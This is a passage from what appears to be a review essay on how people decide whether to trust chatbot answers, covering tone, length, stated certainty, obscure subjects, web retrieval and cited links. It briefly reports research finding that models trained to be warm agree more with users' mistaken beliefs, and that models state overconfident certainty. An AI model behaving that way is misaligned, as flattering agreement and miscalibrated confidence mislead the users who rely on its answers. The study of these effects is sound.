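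These scores may be partly reasonable, because the causes of crime usually change more slowly than the number of crimes. But the form also asked specifically whether the information was up to date, and the evaluators sometimes judged how detailed or well supported an answer was instead.

The evaluators were stricter about a question on changes to Portugal's health service in March 2025. They gave DeepSeek's answer low ratings for how up to date it was, although it had also confused the Portuguese health service with those of Spain and Australia. The date in the question may have prompted them to think about the age of the information, much as the phrase "as of" prompted better answers from the models in ViAdminShift. This is only a guess, since there were three evaluators and a handful of questions.

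In both studies, people seem to have reacted to obvious signs of age. A chatbot that gives the current year as 2022 looks out of date, but a two-year-old reference at the end of a fluent answer is easy to overlook. Neither study was designed to measure whether the age of a topic changes how often people accept answers. The evidence that people prefer chatbots for older topics comes from interviews, comments and surveys, which can't separate the effect of a topic's age from the effects of other differences between history and news.

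Researchers could test the effect of a topic's age directly by asking people the same kind of question about different years, such as who won the Tour de France in 1985, 2005 and 2026, and making the chatbot equally accurate on all of them. They would record people's first answers and then compare how often people switched to the chatbot's answer for each year. They would also need to measure how well participants knew each year's race. People often remember last summer's winner better than the winner from 1985, so they might override the chatbot more on the recent race because they already had an answer of their own.

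## How people judge what a chatbot is likely to know

To choose well between accepting, checking and overriding an answer, a person needs an estimate of *m*, the chance that the chatbot is right. Users rarely have one. Companies publish test scores, but an average over thousands of exam questions is little help in judging an answer about who built a particular bridge. People therefore go by how well the answer reads, how long it is, how sure and friendly it sounds, and how well the chatbot answered earlier questions.

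Most of these cues work reasonably well on other people. A friend who doesn't know when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened will usually hesitate, keep the reply short or admit to guessing. With a chatbot, a cue helps only if it is stronger in right answers than in wrong ones.

### Fluency and length

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that users mistake polish for reliability, and that models add to the effect by imitating experts, using citations, neat structure and assertive phrasing. People usually need some knowledge to write like that, but a model produces the same style whether or not its facts are right.

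The length of an answer isn't a much better guide to what a chatbot knows. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, had GPT-5 and two small open models write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, some famous (the Yangtze) and some obscure (the Pequonnock River). GPT-5 wrote an average of 11.8 sentences about the most-viewed rivers on Wikipedia and 9.6 about the least-viewed, while the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported fell more steeply, from 74% to 50%. For cars, the answers were equally long whether the model was famous or not. Answers about obscure rivers and disasters did use a narrower vocabulary, but the researchers found this by pooling many answers, and a reader wouldn't notice it in a single one.

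Readers nevertheless treat length as a good sign, as a set of experiments on confidence found.

### The model's confidence and the reader's

A model assigns a probability to its answer. Users don't normally see this number, but it is a fairly good guide to whether the answer is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how much of that information reaches users.

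For academic multiple-choice questions, the researchers used the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and used the probability it gave to "true". Then 301 people in the US each read answers to 40 questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. In the first experiment, 122 of them saw the models' ordinary explanations.

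The researchers measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The score was how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%, and perfect judgment 100%.

| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
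| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 78% | 59% |

Readers did only slightly better than guessing. They also overestimated how often the multiple-choice answers were right, but this error is more understandable. The researchers had picked questions from across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them, and someone used to a more accurate chatbot had reason to expect more. The percentages in the table don't depend on how many answers are right, so this explanation doesn't apply to them.

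In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations in three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest gave just the answer and a phrase about certainty, in about nine words. Each increase in length made readers more confident, but not better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They told them apart 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the shortest, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

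On the multiple-choice questions, people also had to give their own answers, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. The model was right on 39% of the questions where they chose a different answer, compared with about 50% overall, so people tended to override it when it was more likely to be wrong. But their own answers to those questions were right even less often, 33% of the time.

### Stated certainty

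The explanations in the second experiment also varied in how sure they sounded. For all three models, "I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence and "I am sure" raised it. The researchers had told the models which phrase to use regardless of their confidence, so readers were responding to the words alone. Matching the words to the model's confidence made readers better judges. UC Irvine (2025) noted when a journal published the work that chatbots don't usually indicate how sure they are unless asked.

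People pay close attention to such phrases when they appear. *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) used a trivia game in nine studies with 450 people. Players saw a question and the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", but not the answer. They then either relied on the AI, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or chose to look the answer up later for no points.

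The 2024 version of *Rel-A.I.*, which covers three experiments with 50 people each, gives these reliance rates for two of the subjects:

| Opening words | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Certain ("Undoubtedly it's...") | 90% | 83% |
| Fairly sure ("I believe it's...") | 59% | 50% |
| Unsure ("It could be...") | 15% | 7% |

The wording changed reliance by about 75 points, though players had little other information. The subject matter also affected reliance. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people think of computers as good at calculation and assume the same of chatbots, which at the time did arithmetic by predicting text.

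The same phrase can also mean different things from different chatbots. Players relied on fairly sure answers about 5 points more often when the AI was otherwise unsure than when it was otherwise certain. "I believe it's" sounds more confident from an AI that keeps saying "it could be". People interpret each other the same way, so developers can't assume that a phrase will have a fixed effect.

Chatbots often express certainty inaccurately, which makes it a less useful cue to whether their answers are right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a simple statistical test on a model's internal activity could predict how often it would answer a question correctly, but the internal pattern behind its stated confidence was almost unrelated to the activity that predicted accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan,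 Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at tasks. All of them were overconfident, though most did better than chance at telling which tasks they would get right. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among Claude models. Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" may therefore help a user judge its answer, but less than the model's internal activity could.

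### Politeness, warmth and human-likeness

Zhou and colleagues also tested greetings such as "I'm happy to help!". Their summary is that people rely 30% more on the AI because they see it as more competent. The effect looks smaller in the 2024 version, where one AI opened half its replies with a greeting and another gave the same replies without any. The greetings made the AI seem 33% warmer and 8% more competent, but raised reliance by only 1.7% on average, and by 2.9% for "I'm happy to help!". The 30% was the difference in reliance between players who ended up thinking the greeting AI was much more competent and players who didn't. Players who had decided to rely on it may also have rated it more highly afterward. A greeting therefore seems to affect reliance far less than "I'm certain" does, at least on average.

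A friendly manner throughout a conversation may do more, as the chatbot with compliments and emojis in *The Decision to Verify* did.

Warmth can also be a sign of lower accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) compared five models with versions trained to give warmer replies. The warm versions' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on safety-critical tasks, including factual and medical ones. They were also more likely to agree with a user's mistaken belief, especially when the user sounded sad. These results apply to models trained to be warm, and adding a greeting to a finished answer doesn't make it less accurate.

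Some people say they would accept less accuracy in return for a chatbot that feels human. *Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025) surveyed 173 people in the US about using ChatGPT and Google to look things up. Of these, 113 used both every day, and 60 used only Google every day. The table gives their average agreement on a five-point scale.

| Statement | Daily users of both | Daily users of Google only |
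|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT is trustworthy | 4.30 | 3.47 |
| ChatGPT has human-like qualities | 3.97 | 3.03 |
| I would prefer ChatGPT because it is human-like, despite incorrect or misleading information | 3.52 | 2.72 |

Trust and perceived human-likeness often went together, and 70% of the daily users of both rated ChatGPT high on each. But the survey can't show that seeming human causes trust, because people who like ChatGPT may use it more, trust it more and describe it more kindly. The last statement is also hard to interpret, because someone could agree with it while thinking incorrect information is rare. Respondents also never had to choose between a correct answer and a friendlier one.

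### What one answer suggests about the next

Seeing a chatbot get something right or wrong gives a person better evidence of what it knows than its tone does, but it is hard to decide which other questions that evidence applies to.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people judging what a language model is likely to know. Each person estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

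For most random pairs of questions, seeing the chatbot's answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. This is often sensible, since an answer about a sitcom is poor evidence about arithmetic. A program that the researchers trained on the data to predict people's reactions put the average chance of revision at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, which suggests that people give more weight to mistakes than to successes.

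People know roughly which skills go together in other people. Someone who can do college physics can almost certainly add, because they had to learn addition first. A model's skills needn't come in that order. Llama 2, for example, correctly answered a question about consumer spending, which raised people's expectations of its arithmetic, but it then got a basic sum wrong.

Vafa and colleagues use an invented example to show how a more capable model can give a user worse results. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user soon learns to ask the first model only arithmetic questions, and gets only right answers. After seeing the second model solve a hard calculus problem, the same user concludes that it can do all mathematics and asks it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, so a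 third of its answers are wrong.

The researchers looked for this pattern in eight real models by comparing their answers with the expectations people would have formed. GPT-4 matched expectations best when right and wrong answers counted equally, but it came last when mistakes counted so heavily that a person would need to be 99% sure the model was right before using it. This evidence is weaker than the argument itself, because GPT-4's score in the second case was close to the best model's (0.379 against 0.392) and the expectations came from the trained program, not from people who had used GPT-4.

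Other experiments support the idea that people judge AI as if it were a person. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing that they weren't. In *Human Learning about AI* (2024), people predicted ChatGPT's success on mathematics problems from how hard the problems were for humans. That difficulty was unrelated to ChatGPT's results, and seeing many results didn't fully correct the mistake. Making the AI seem less human reduced overuse, so a human-like manner may mislead people about both what a chatbot can do and how far to trust it.

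If people think this way, a mistake on an easy task should put them off more than a mistake on a hard one. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this with 577 US adults and found no clear difference. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five mistakes, on either the simplest or the most complex ones. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. Bids averaged 23 cents after mistakes on simple diagrams and 25 cents after mistakes on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

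Average bids fell from 27 cents after one mistake to 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool kept succeeding at the same rates, the chance to use it would be worth 45, 35 and 25 cents respectively, so its value fell by 20 cents while bids fell by only 6. Participants had to write the tool's instructions, so they may reasonably have doubted that they would get the same results. Still, they seem to have distinguished too little between a tool that was right nine times in ten and one that was right half the time. It is unknown whether the same holds for factual answers.

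### Subjects that few people have written about

A model is more likely to answer a factual question correctly when a lot of text exists about the subject. How difficult the question is for a person is a poor guide. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts its training text better. A fact that appears once barely affects those numbers, while one that appears in thousands of documents, in many wordings, affects them repeatedly. *RPDR* (2026) adds that models tend to mix up rare facts with more popular ones. Asked who built a little-known Australian bridge, a model might name Dorman Long because that name often appears near "bridge" and "Sydney".

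The largest models have stored more rare facts than their mistakes suggest. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, without web search. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to that fact and having it fill in what came next. They then tested recall with four questions, without the passage. Two asked for the fact directly, such as where Oasis played its first gig, and two asked in reverse, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model had to pass all four to count as recalling the fact.

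GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but the best models failed to recall 25% to 33% of them when they answered immediately. The gap between popular and obscure facts was only a few percentage points in storage but often more than 25 in recall. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly. A chatbot may therefore be much more reliable on obscure subjects in a slower, reasoning mode. But every fact in the test came from Wikipedia, so the results don't cover subjects too obscure to have a page there.

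Braslavski and colleagues found a similar drop for longer answers. They divided the subjects in each category into three groups with equal total Wikipedia page views. The table gives the share of GPT-5's claims that the subject's Wikipedia page supported.

| Subject | Most viewed | Middle | Least viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 74% | 63% | 50% |
| Natural disasters | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Car models | 77% | 72% | 63% |

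Unsupported claims can still be true, because pages on obscure subjects tend to be short and leave out many facts. When the researchers also checked claims against other Wikipedia pages, the gap between the most and least viewed subjects shrank from 24 points to 13 for rivers, from 25 to 14 for disasters and from 14 to 8 for cars. Some of this narrowing came from lower scores for famous subjects, perhaps because the extra pages made the checking program less accurate.

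*LLMpedia* (2026), which had a model write encyclopedia articles from memory, separates false claims from unsupported ones. Wikipedia contradicted 0.8% of the model's claims about the subjects of its 1,000 most-edited articles, and neither confirmed nor contradicted another 13.3%. This suggests that outright errors can be rare on very well-known subjects.

River lengths provide a check that doesn't depend on how long a page is. GPT-5's average error was 10% for the most-viewed rivers, 4% for the middle group and 17% for the least-viewed. The small Llama model's average error rose from 7% for the most-viewed rivers to 63% for the least-viewed. Obscurity seems to reduce accuracy much more in small models than in large ones.

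At least one recent model doesn't fit the pattern. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested 600 subjects and measured their popularity by the number of entries in the database Wikidata. For DeepSeek V3.2, the share of correct claims rose from 37% on the least popular subjects to 48% on the most popular. For GPT-5.4, it fell from 69% to 62%, while the share of known facts it included rose from 34% to 47%. GPT-5.4 apparently said more about popular subjects and made more mistakes as a result. A model that says little about an obscure subject can be accurate in what it says, but a user who asks for a specific fact may still not get it.

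### Web retrieval and obscure subjects

Looking things up should help most with rare facts, such as the length of an obscure river, because one good page is enough. *Look It Up* (2025) found that built-in web search could substantially improve accuracy, and that a single search was often enough when the fact was stable, as a river's length is.

A search system can be weak on rare subjects, just as the chatbot's model can. Many search systems find pages by comparing numerical representations of the question and of each page, and they too learn these representations from text. According to *With Argus Eyes* (2026), these systems systematically miss rare subjects, so search alone can't make up for what the model doesn't know about them.

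In *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026), a system with retrieval answered 74% of questions correctly when the subject's Wikipedia page had more than 10,000 views a month, and 41% when it had fewer than 100. In 26% of the 1,200 failures the researchers examined, the subject was missing from the collection the system searched. In 12%, the system failed to find material that was there, and in 8% it found the right material but still answered wrongly. The questions were about pictures, and the system searched only Wikipedia and Wikidata, so a chatbot that answers typed questions by searching the web would probably do better. It is unclear how much of the gap between popular and obscure subjects would remain, because none of these tests compares the same obscure questions with open web search on and off.

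### Unfamiliar to the user, or rare in the text?

People defer readily when they are unsure, and models are usually weaker on subjects that few people have written about. It would be easy to conclude that people defer most where chatbots are least accurate. But a subject can be new to the user and well known to everyone else:

| | Much written about it | Little written about it |
|---|---|---|
| **User knows it** | The opening of the Sydney Harbour Bridge, for an engineer | The footbridge at the end of the user's road |
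| **User doesn't know it** | Osmosis, for someone who never studied biology | A footbridge in a town the user has never visited |

Osmosis is in every biology textbook, so someone who knows nothing about it can accept a chatbot's explanation with little risk. The risk is greatest with a question about a distant footbridge, because the chatbot has little to draw on and the user can't notice a mistake. Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions were of this kind for many participants. People who ask about a footbridge on their own road will often catch a mistake, and may then underrate the chatbot's answers about osmosis.

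What people have heard of and what a chatbot knows probably overlap to some extent, since people are less likely to have heard of things that nobody writes about. But people also ask more about well-known things. On Wikipedia, 81 rivers, 0.2% of those with a page, receive a third of all river page views. If questions to GPT-5 were distributed like these page views, Wikipedia would support about 62% of its claims about rivers, compared with 50% of its claims about the least-viewed group, which contains nearly all rivers.

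None of these experiments measured both how familiar a question was to the user and how much text existed about it, so how far the two overlap is a matter of judgment. People probably defer most on questions that chatbots mostly get right, and a minority of those questions probably produces most of the harm. Suppose that 80% of the questions a person finds unfamiliar are about well-documented subjects, on which a chatbot is right 95% of the time, and 20% are about obscure ones, on which it is right 60% of the time. Someone who accepts every answer will be wrong 12% of the time, and two-thirds of those mistakes will come from the obscure questions. Checking only the obscure questions would catch far more errors for the same effort than checking at random, but the person would have to recognize them, and the length and tone of an answer would not help much.

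## How cited sources change reliance

A chatbot may answer that Dorman Long built the Sydney Harbour Bridge and end with a link to a museum's page. The link lets the user judge the answer by more than its length and tone. They may know and respect the museum even if they know nothing about bridges, and they can check whether the page names Dorman Long.

### Source credibility

*Source credibility* is how expert and honest people believe a source to be. The idea comes from research on persuasion. In 1951, the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on disputed questions, attributing the same article to different sources. For example, some students read that an article on whether a nuclear-powered submarine was yet practical came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Students learned the facts equally well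 whether or not the source was credible, but their opinions moved further toward the article's view when it was. Four weeks later this difference had disappeared, apparently because students no longer connected what they had read with its source.

Expertise and honesty don't always go together. A drug company knows a lot about its product but has a reason to exaggerate the benefits. Still, people who can't judge a claim can often form some view of who is making it.

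The source of a chatbot's answer is less clear than the source of an article presented as the work of *Pravda* or Oppenheimer. The user might take the source to be the chatbot, the cited page or the page's publisher, such as a museum. Someone who respects the museum may trust the whole answer, although the museum didn't write it and the chatbot may have misread the page.

A reference can name a respected publisher and still be inaccurate. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, a researcher scored the references from nine chatbots in July 2025. Qwen's references ranked second for the authority of their sources (3.22 out of 4) but last for accuracy (2.27).

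### The machine heuristic

A chatbot may also seem credible because it is a machine. The *machine heuristic* is the assumption that machines are more objective than people because they follow rules and have no feelings or interests of their own. Someone who assumes this would presumably trust a chatbot more than a human expert who gives the same information.

In February 2024, researchers in Germany tested this with 1,059 people, who all read the same information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some believed it came from a chatbot called ChatAI, and others believed it came from a scientist. On seven-point scales, people rated the scientist as more trustworthy than the chatbot (5.64 against 5.11) and the scientist's information as more credible (5.38 against 4.96). They also thought the scientist was more objective, although the machine heuristic predicts that people will see the chatbot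 as more objective.

A scientist is a demanding comparison, though. The chatbot still scored well above the middle of both scales, so people may consider machines fairly objective, but not more so than scientists. People who rated a source as objective nearly always rated it as trustworthy too. The researchers took this as a sign that perceived objectivity leads to trust, but people may have been reporting one overall impression in both ratings.

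In October 2023, the same team had tested whether a warning would make a chatbot less credible. About half of the 508 participants read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The warning had no clear effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. More than half failed a question about whether they had seen such a warning, but excluding them didn't change the result. How much people already liked chatbots mattered far more. Both experiments measured attitudes, so they don't show whether anyone would follow the chatbot's advice.

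### Evidence or a sign of quality

A citation can reduce overreliance if the user opens the page, finds that it contradicts the answer and rejects the answer. But it can increase overreliance if the user takes the link as a sign that the answer is sound and so doesn't open it. One person interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". Another said they would probably skip the links when in a hurry.

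A link can make checking easier but also make it seem less necessary. In the earlier example with £10 at stake, a person who could only guess was better off accepting the answer, because a check was worth £1.50 and cost £2.50. If a link cuts the cost to £1, the person should check. But if the link also convinces them that the chatbot is 95% likely to be right instead of 85%, a check seems worth only 50p, and they accept the answer without opening the link.

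Links are too common in chatbot answers to be a useful sign that an answer is right. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 queries on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini, and 91% of the answers had citations in the text. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found no clear relationship between how often six models cited sources and how often they were right about news. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited them in 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time. However, six models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

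The number of links may be even less informative. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Claude gave exactly ten references for every question, which the researchers suspected was due to a fixed setting.

### What links did to right and wrong answers

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative experiments on links, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each, such as whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. Participants couldn't search the web themselves. Their final answers matched ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and 9 of the 13 where it was wrong.

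Participants then retried the same questions with follow-up prompts, such as a request for sources. Over both rounds, ChatGPT gave sources 47 times and people checked them 30 times. In 11 cases, someone reached the right answer although ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those the person had checked sources. One participant accepted ChatGPT's answer to a puzzle about grains of rice on a Go board, then looked at the sources and realized that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong. In 4 of the 30 cases where people checked sources, they still ended up agreeing with a wrong answer.

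People may check answers more when a researcher is listening, so Kim and colleagues ran a controlled online experiment with 308 US adults. Each participant answered eight questions that had two possible answers, and saw one prepared reply to each question from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were right, half included an explanation and half included three links, in every combination. The links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate.

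The table shows how often people's final answers matched Theta's.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Theta was right** | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| **Theta was wrong** | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

When answers came without an explanation, links raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10. When answers included an explanation, links raised agreement with right answers by only 2 points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by only 6. The difference between the effects on right and wrong answers was statistically significant, but the 6-point rise was not significant by itself. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers.

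People agreed with bare answers more often when the answers were wrong than when they were right, because of the researchers' choice of questions. The researchers based the questions on surprising facts from children's books and kept only those that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test got right. Many participants would therefore have given the wrong answer without Theta, and the researchers did not record participants' answers before showing them Theta's.

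Links also made people more confident in their final answers, whether Theta was right or wrong. When Theta's answers came without explanations, links raised average confidence from 4.55 to 5.50 out of 7 when Theta was right and from 4.92 to 5.43 when it was wrong. Part of the rise for wrong answers may come from people who opened a link, found the mistake and became sure of the right answer. But some participants wrote that just having links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers because there were no links, which will lead people to reject right answers too.

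People opened at least one link for 26% of the answers that had them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened any and 45 opened at least one every time. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time. Those who had links but didn't open them were right 24% of the time, and people without links 20% of the time. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. After opening an accurate, relevant page, people still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time. They may not have found the right passage, or may have believed Theta anyway.

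These figures also suggest that clicking on links accounts for only a little over half of the improvement on wrong answers. The rest came from people who didn't open any. Seeing the links may have made them think for longer, or this part may be due to chance.

The best format depends on how accurate the chatbot is. People were least often misled by wrong answers when they saw links alone, and they accepted right answers most often when they saw links with an explanation. If people behaved the same way with a better chatbot, they would get more questions right with links and an explanation than with links alone whenever the chatbot was right more than about 57% of the time. If the chatbot was right 90% of the time, they would get 74% of the questions right with both and 69% with links alone.

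Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues prepared for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by accident, and the three questions they appeared in may have differed from the others in other ways.

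### Trust in citations that few people check

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, measured trust rather than agreement. In March 2024, they had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Each citation was a number in brackets, and hovering over it revealed a web address. Some participants got addresses from a Google search for the text of the answer, and others got addresses picked at random from those for other people's questions.

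Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The gap between one and five could easily be due to chance. Having any citation had a small effect, less than a fifth of a standard deviation. People hovered over citations for only 10% of the answers that had them, and reported trust was lower among those who checked more often. Ding and colleagues interpret this as a sign that distrustful people monitor the chatbot more, though what people found when they checked may also have lowered their trust.

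*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* is best known for the finding that even random citations raise trust, but the evidence for this is weak. According to the paper's supplement, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points after adjustment for age, education and other characteristics. Random citations scored 0.27 points lower than relevant ones, a gain of only 0.13 over no citations. The analysis also treated 3,040 ratings as though each came from a different person, when each person had given about ten. This makes small differences look more certain than they are.

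Much of the 0.27-point gap in trust between answers with relevant citations and answers with random ones may come from chance differences between the groups. People could recognize a random citation only by hovering over it, which they did for a tenth of the answers. To produce the whole gap, trust in those answers would have to fall by almost 3 points. But the answers with random citations that people checked averaged 7.55, less than a point below the average for all answers with citations. People also did not trust later answers less after checking a random citation.

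Sohn, Hong and Park (2025), in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, gave six people trivia questions with ChatGPT answers, half of which were wrong, and a button that opened the source. Participants checked 70% of the sources when the answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30% when it didn't. After checking, they adopted 58% of the answers when the source matched and 16% when it was unrelated.

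These results make sense, but six people are too few to establish them, and the figures are hard to reconcile. Combined with the overall adoption rates, they imply that when people didn't check the source, they adopted 99% of the answers with unrelated sources and 62% of those with matching sources, though they had no obvious way to tell the two apart. An irrelevant source also doesn't make an answer wrong, so someone who rejects every answer with a bad link will reject some correct ones.

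### How the display of sources matters

Because people open so few links, designers have tried to make sources easier to see. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, tested four layouts on 372 people, who used a chatbot to research a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the US should provide universal health care. Sources appeared in a list that users had to expand, in a card that popped up when they hovered over a citation, in a list below the answer, or in a sidebar next to the relevant text.

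The layout of the sources affected how people used them. People with the expandable list spent an average of 69 seconds reading sources, compared with 52 seconds for the sidebar and 23 seconds for the pop-up cards. In every layout, people opened less than one source per message on average. The layout had no clear effect on people's trust in the chatbot or how transparent they found it.

The sidebar seemed to help people cope with many sources. Compared with the essays of people who had the expandable list, the essays of people with the sidebar scored worse for critical thinking when there were few citations and better when there were many. The published coefficients put the crossover at very roughly 20 citations over a whole conversation, and people saw about 26 on average. However, an AI model graded the essays. The task also required everyone to cite at least four sources, which gave them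 more reason to look at sources than someone who only wants to know when a bridge opened.

The main experiment in *When Should I Trust This?* comes close to separating the effect of seeing a citation from the effect of reading the source. Each of its 5,151 participants saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, so they couldn't open any sources. Participants who saw source icons below the answer didn't give it clearly higher ratings for accuracy or trustworthiness than those who saw no icons. This fits the small effect that Ding and colleagues found, and suggests that just seeing a source changes trust only slightly.

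Showing people the evidence may work better than only telling them it exists. People interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* preferred displays that quoted the relevant passage, because these took less effort to check. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that connected a chatbot's claims about data to the analysis behind them. People tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with these citations. When the system also highlighted inconsistencies, they rated incorrect claims as less accurate. These results are also ratings, so they don't show that people would make better decisions.

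### How often cited pages support the answer

Kim and colleagues' participants had good links, but users of real systems often don't. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,610 health questions to Google in September 2026 and got AI summaries for 3,481 of them. They used a program to compare the summaries' statements with the pages cited for them. After correcting for the program's mistakes, they estimated that the cited pages supported 57% of the statements with citations. Of all the statements, 21% were factual claims with no citation.

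An unsupported statement can still be true. For example, one summary told the parent of a child who had bumped their head to keep the child awake. None of the cited pages included that instruction, but this shows only that it came from somewhere else. Across the summaries, the share of supported statements was unrelated to accuracy, which Agnoli and colleagues judged by criteria that doctors had written. Users therefore can't assume that a summary with faithful citations is medically sound. Summaries were more likely to cite nothing on high-risk questions (18%) than on low-risk ones (6%).

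Other estimates are more favorable. Agnoli and colleagues mention an earlier audit of Google's summaries on non-medical questions, which found that the cited pages didn't support 11% of claims. Sohn and colleagues mention a figure of about 25% for ChatGPT's citations. The systems, subjects and standards of support differ, so no single rate applies to chatbots in general.

Some of these failures are hard to notice even with the source open, because the page is real and on the right subject. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) examined how models describe earlier papers when someone asks whether a research question is new. In one test, the researchers supplied the papers, and independent checks rejected 26 of the 38 claims that a paper nearly matched the question. A reader who saw only a paper's title might well have believed the claim.

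### When links reduce overreliance

Kim and colleagues found that links reduced agreement with wrong answers, while Ding and colleagues found that they raised trust. These findings are compatible, because the links in Kim and colleagues' study also raised confidence. A link can make most users a little more comfortable with an answer and lead a few to discover that it is wrong. Ding and colleagues measured only trust, so they couldn't have detected a fall in overreliance.

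A link corrects a mistake only if the user opens it, the page contradicts the chatbot, and the user notices the contradiction and believes the page. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who opened a link when Theta was wrong were right about 17 points more often than people who had no links. If opening links caused all of this difference, and people opened them for a quarter of the wrong answers, links would prevent about 4 mistakes per 100 wrong answers. If people opened them for only 10%, links would prevent fewer than 2. Pages that don't address the claim would reduce the benefit further.

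Links are therefore most likely to help users catch a wrong answer when the evidence is short, easy to find and clearly in conflict with the answer, and when users have a reason to check. If users see a row of link icons under a fluent explanation and don't open them, the links are likely to do little more than raise trust. No large experiment has yet tested the case that worries researchers most, in which a wrong answer links to real pages that don't support it.

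Opening the cited page also can't catch every kind of mistake. Readers can see the error if a chatbot misread a museum's page about the bridge, but if the museum has the date wrong and the chatbot copied it, the page will match the chatbot's answer. A second page might give the right date, but in *The Decision to Verify*, people treated a single source that agreed with the chatbot as enough confirmation.

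## Chatbots and search engines compared as sources

If someone asks a traditional search engine who built the Sydney Harbour Bridge, it returns a list of pages, perhaps from a museum, an encyclopedia and a travel blog. Each result shows the site's name and a few lines from the page. The user decides which pages to open and what to conclude from them. A chatbot does both steps for the user and replies with one answer.

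### One answer or several sources

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, place search engines and chatbots at opposite ends of a scale. A search engine shows passages copied from its sources, while a chatbot rewrites, combines and adds to them. Answers made mostly of quotations fall in between, as do answers that paraphrase their sources without adding anything.

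In the study, people judged seven systems along this scale on four kinds of question, including ordinary web searches and medical questions. Moving from copied passages toward free rewriting made answers seem up to 200% more useful. It also cut the share of properly cited sentences by up to 50%, and people took up to three times as long to check the citations. Rewritten answers are harder to check because their sentences no longer match those of their sources.

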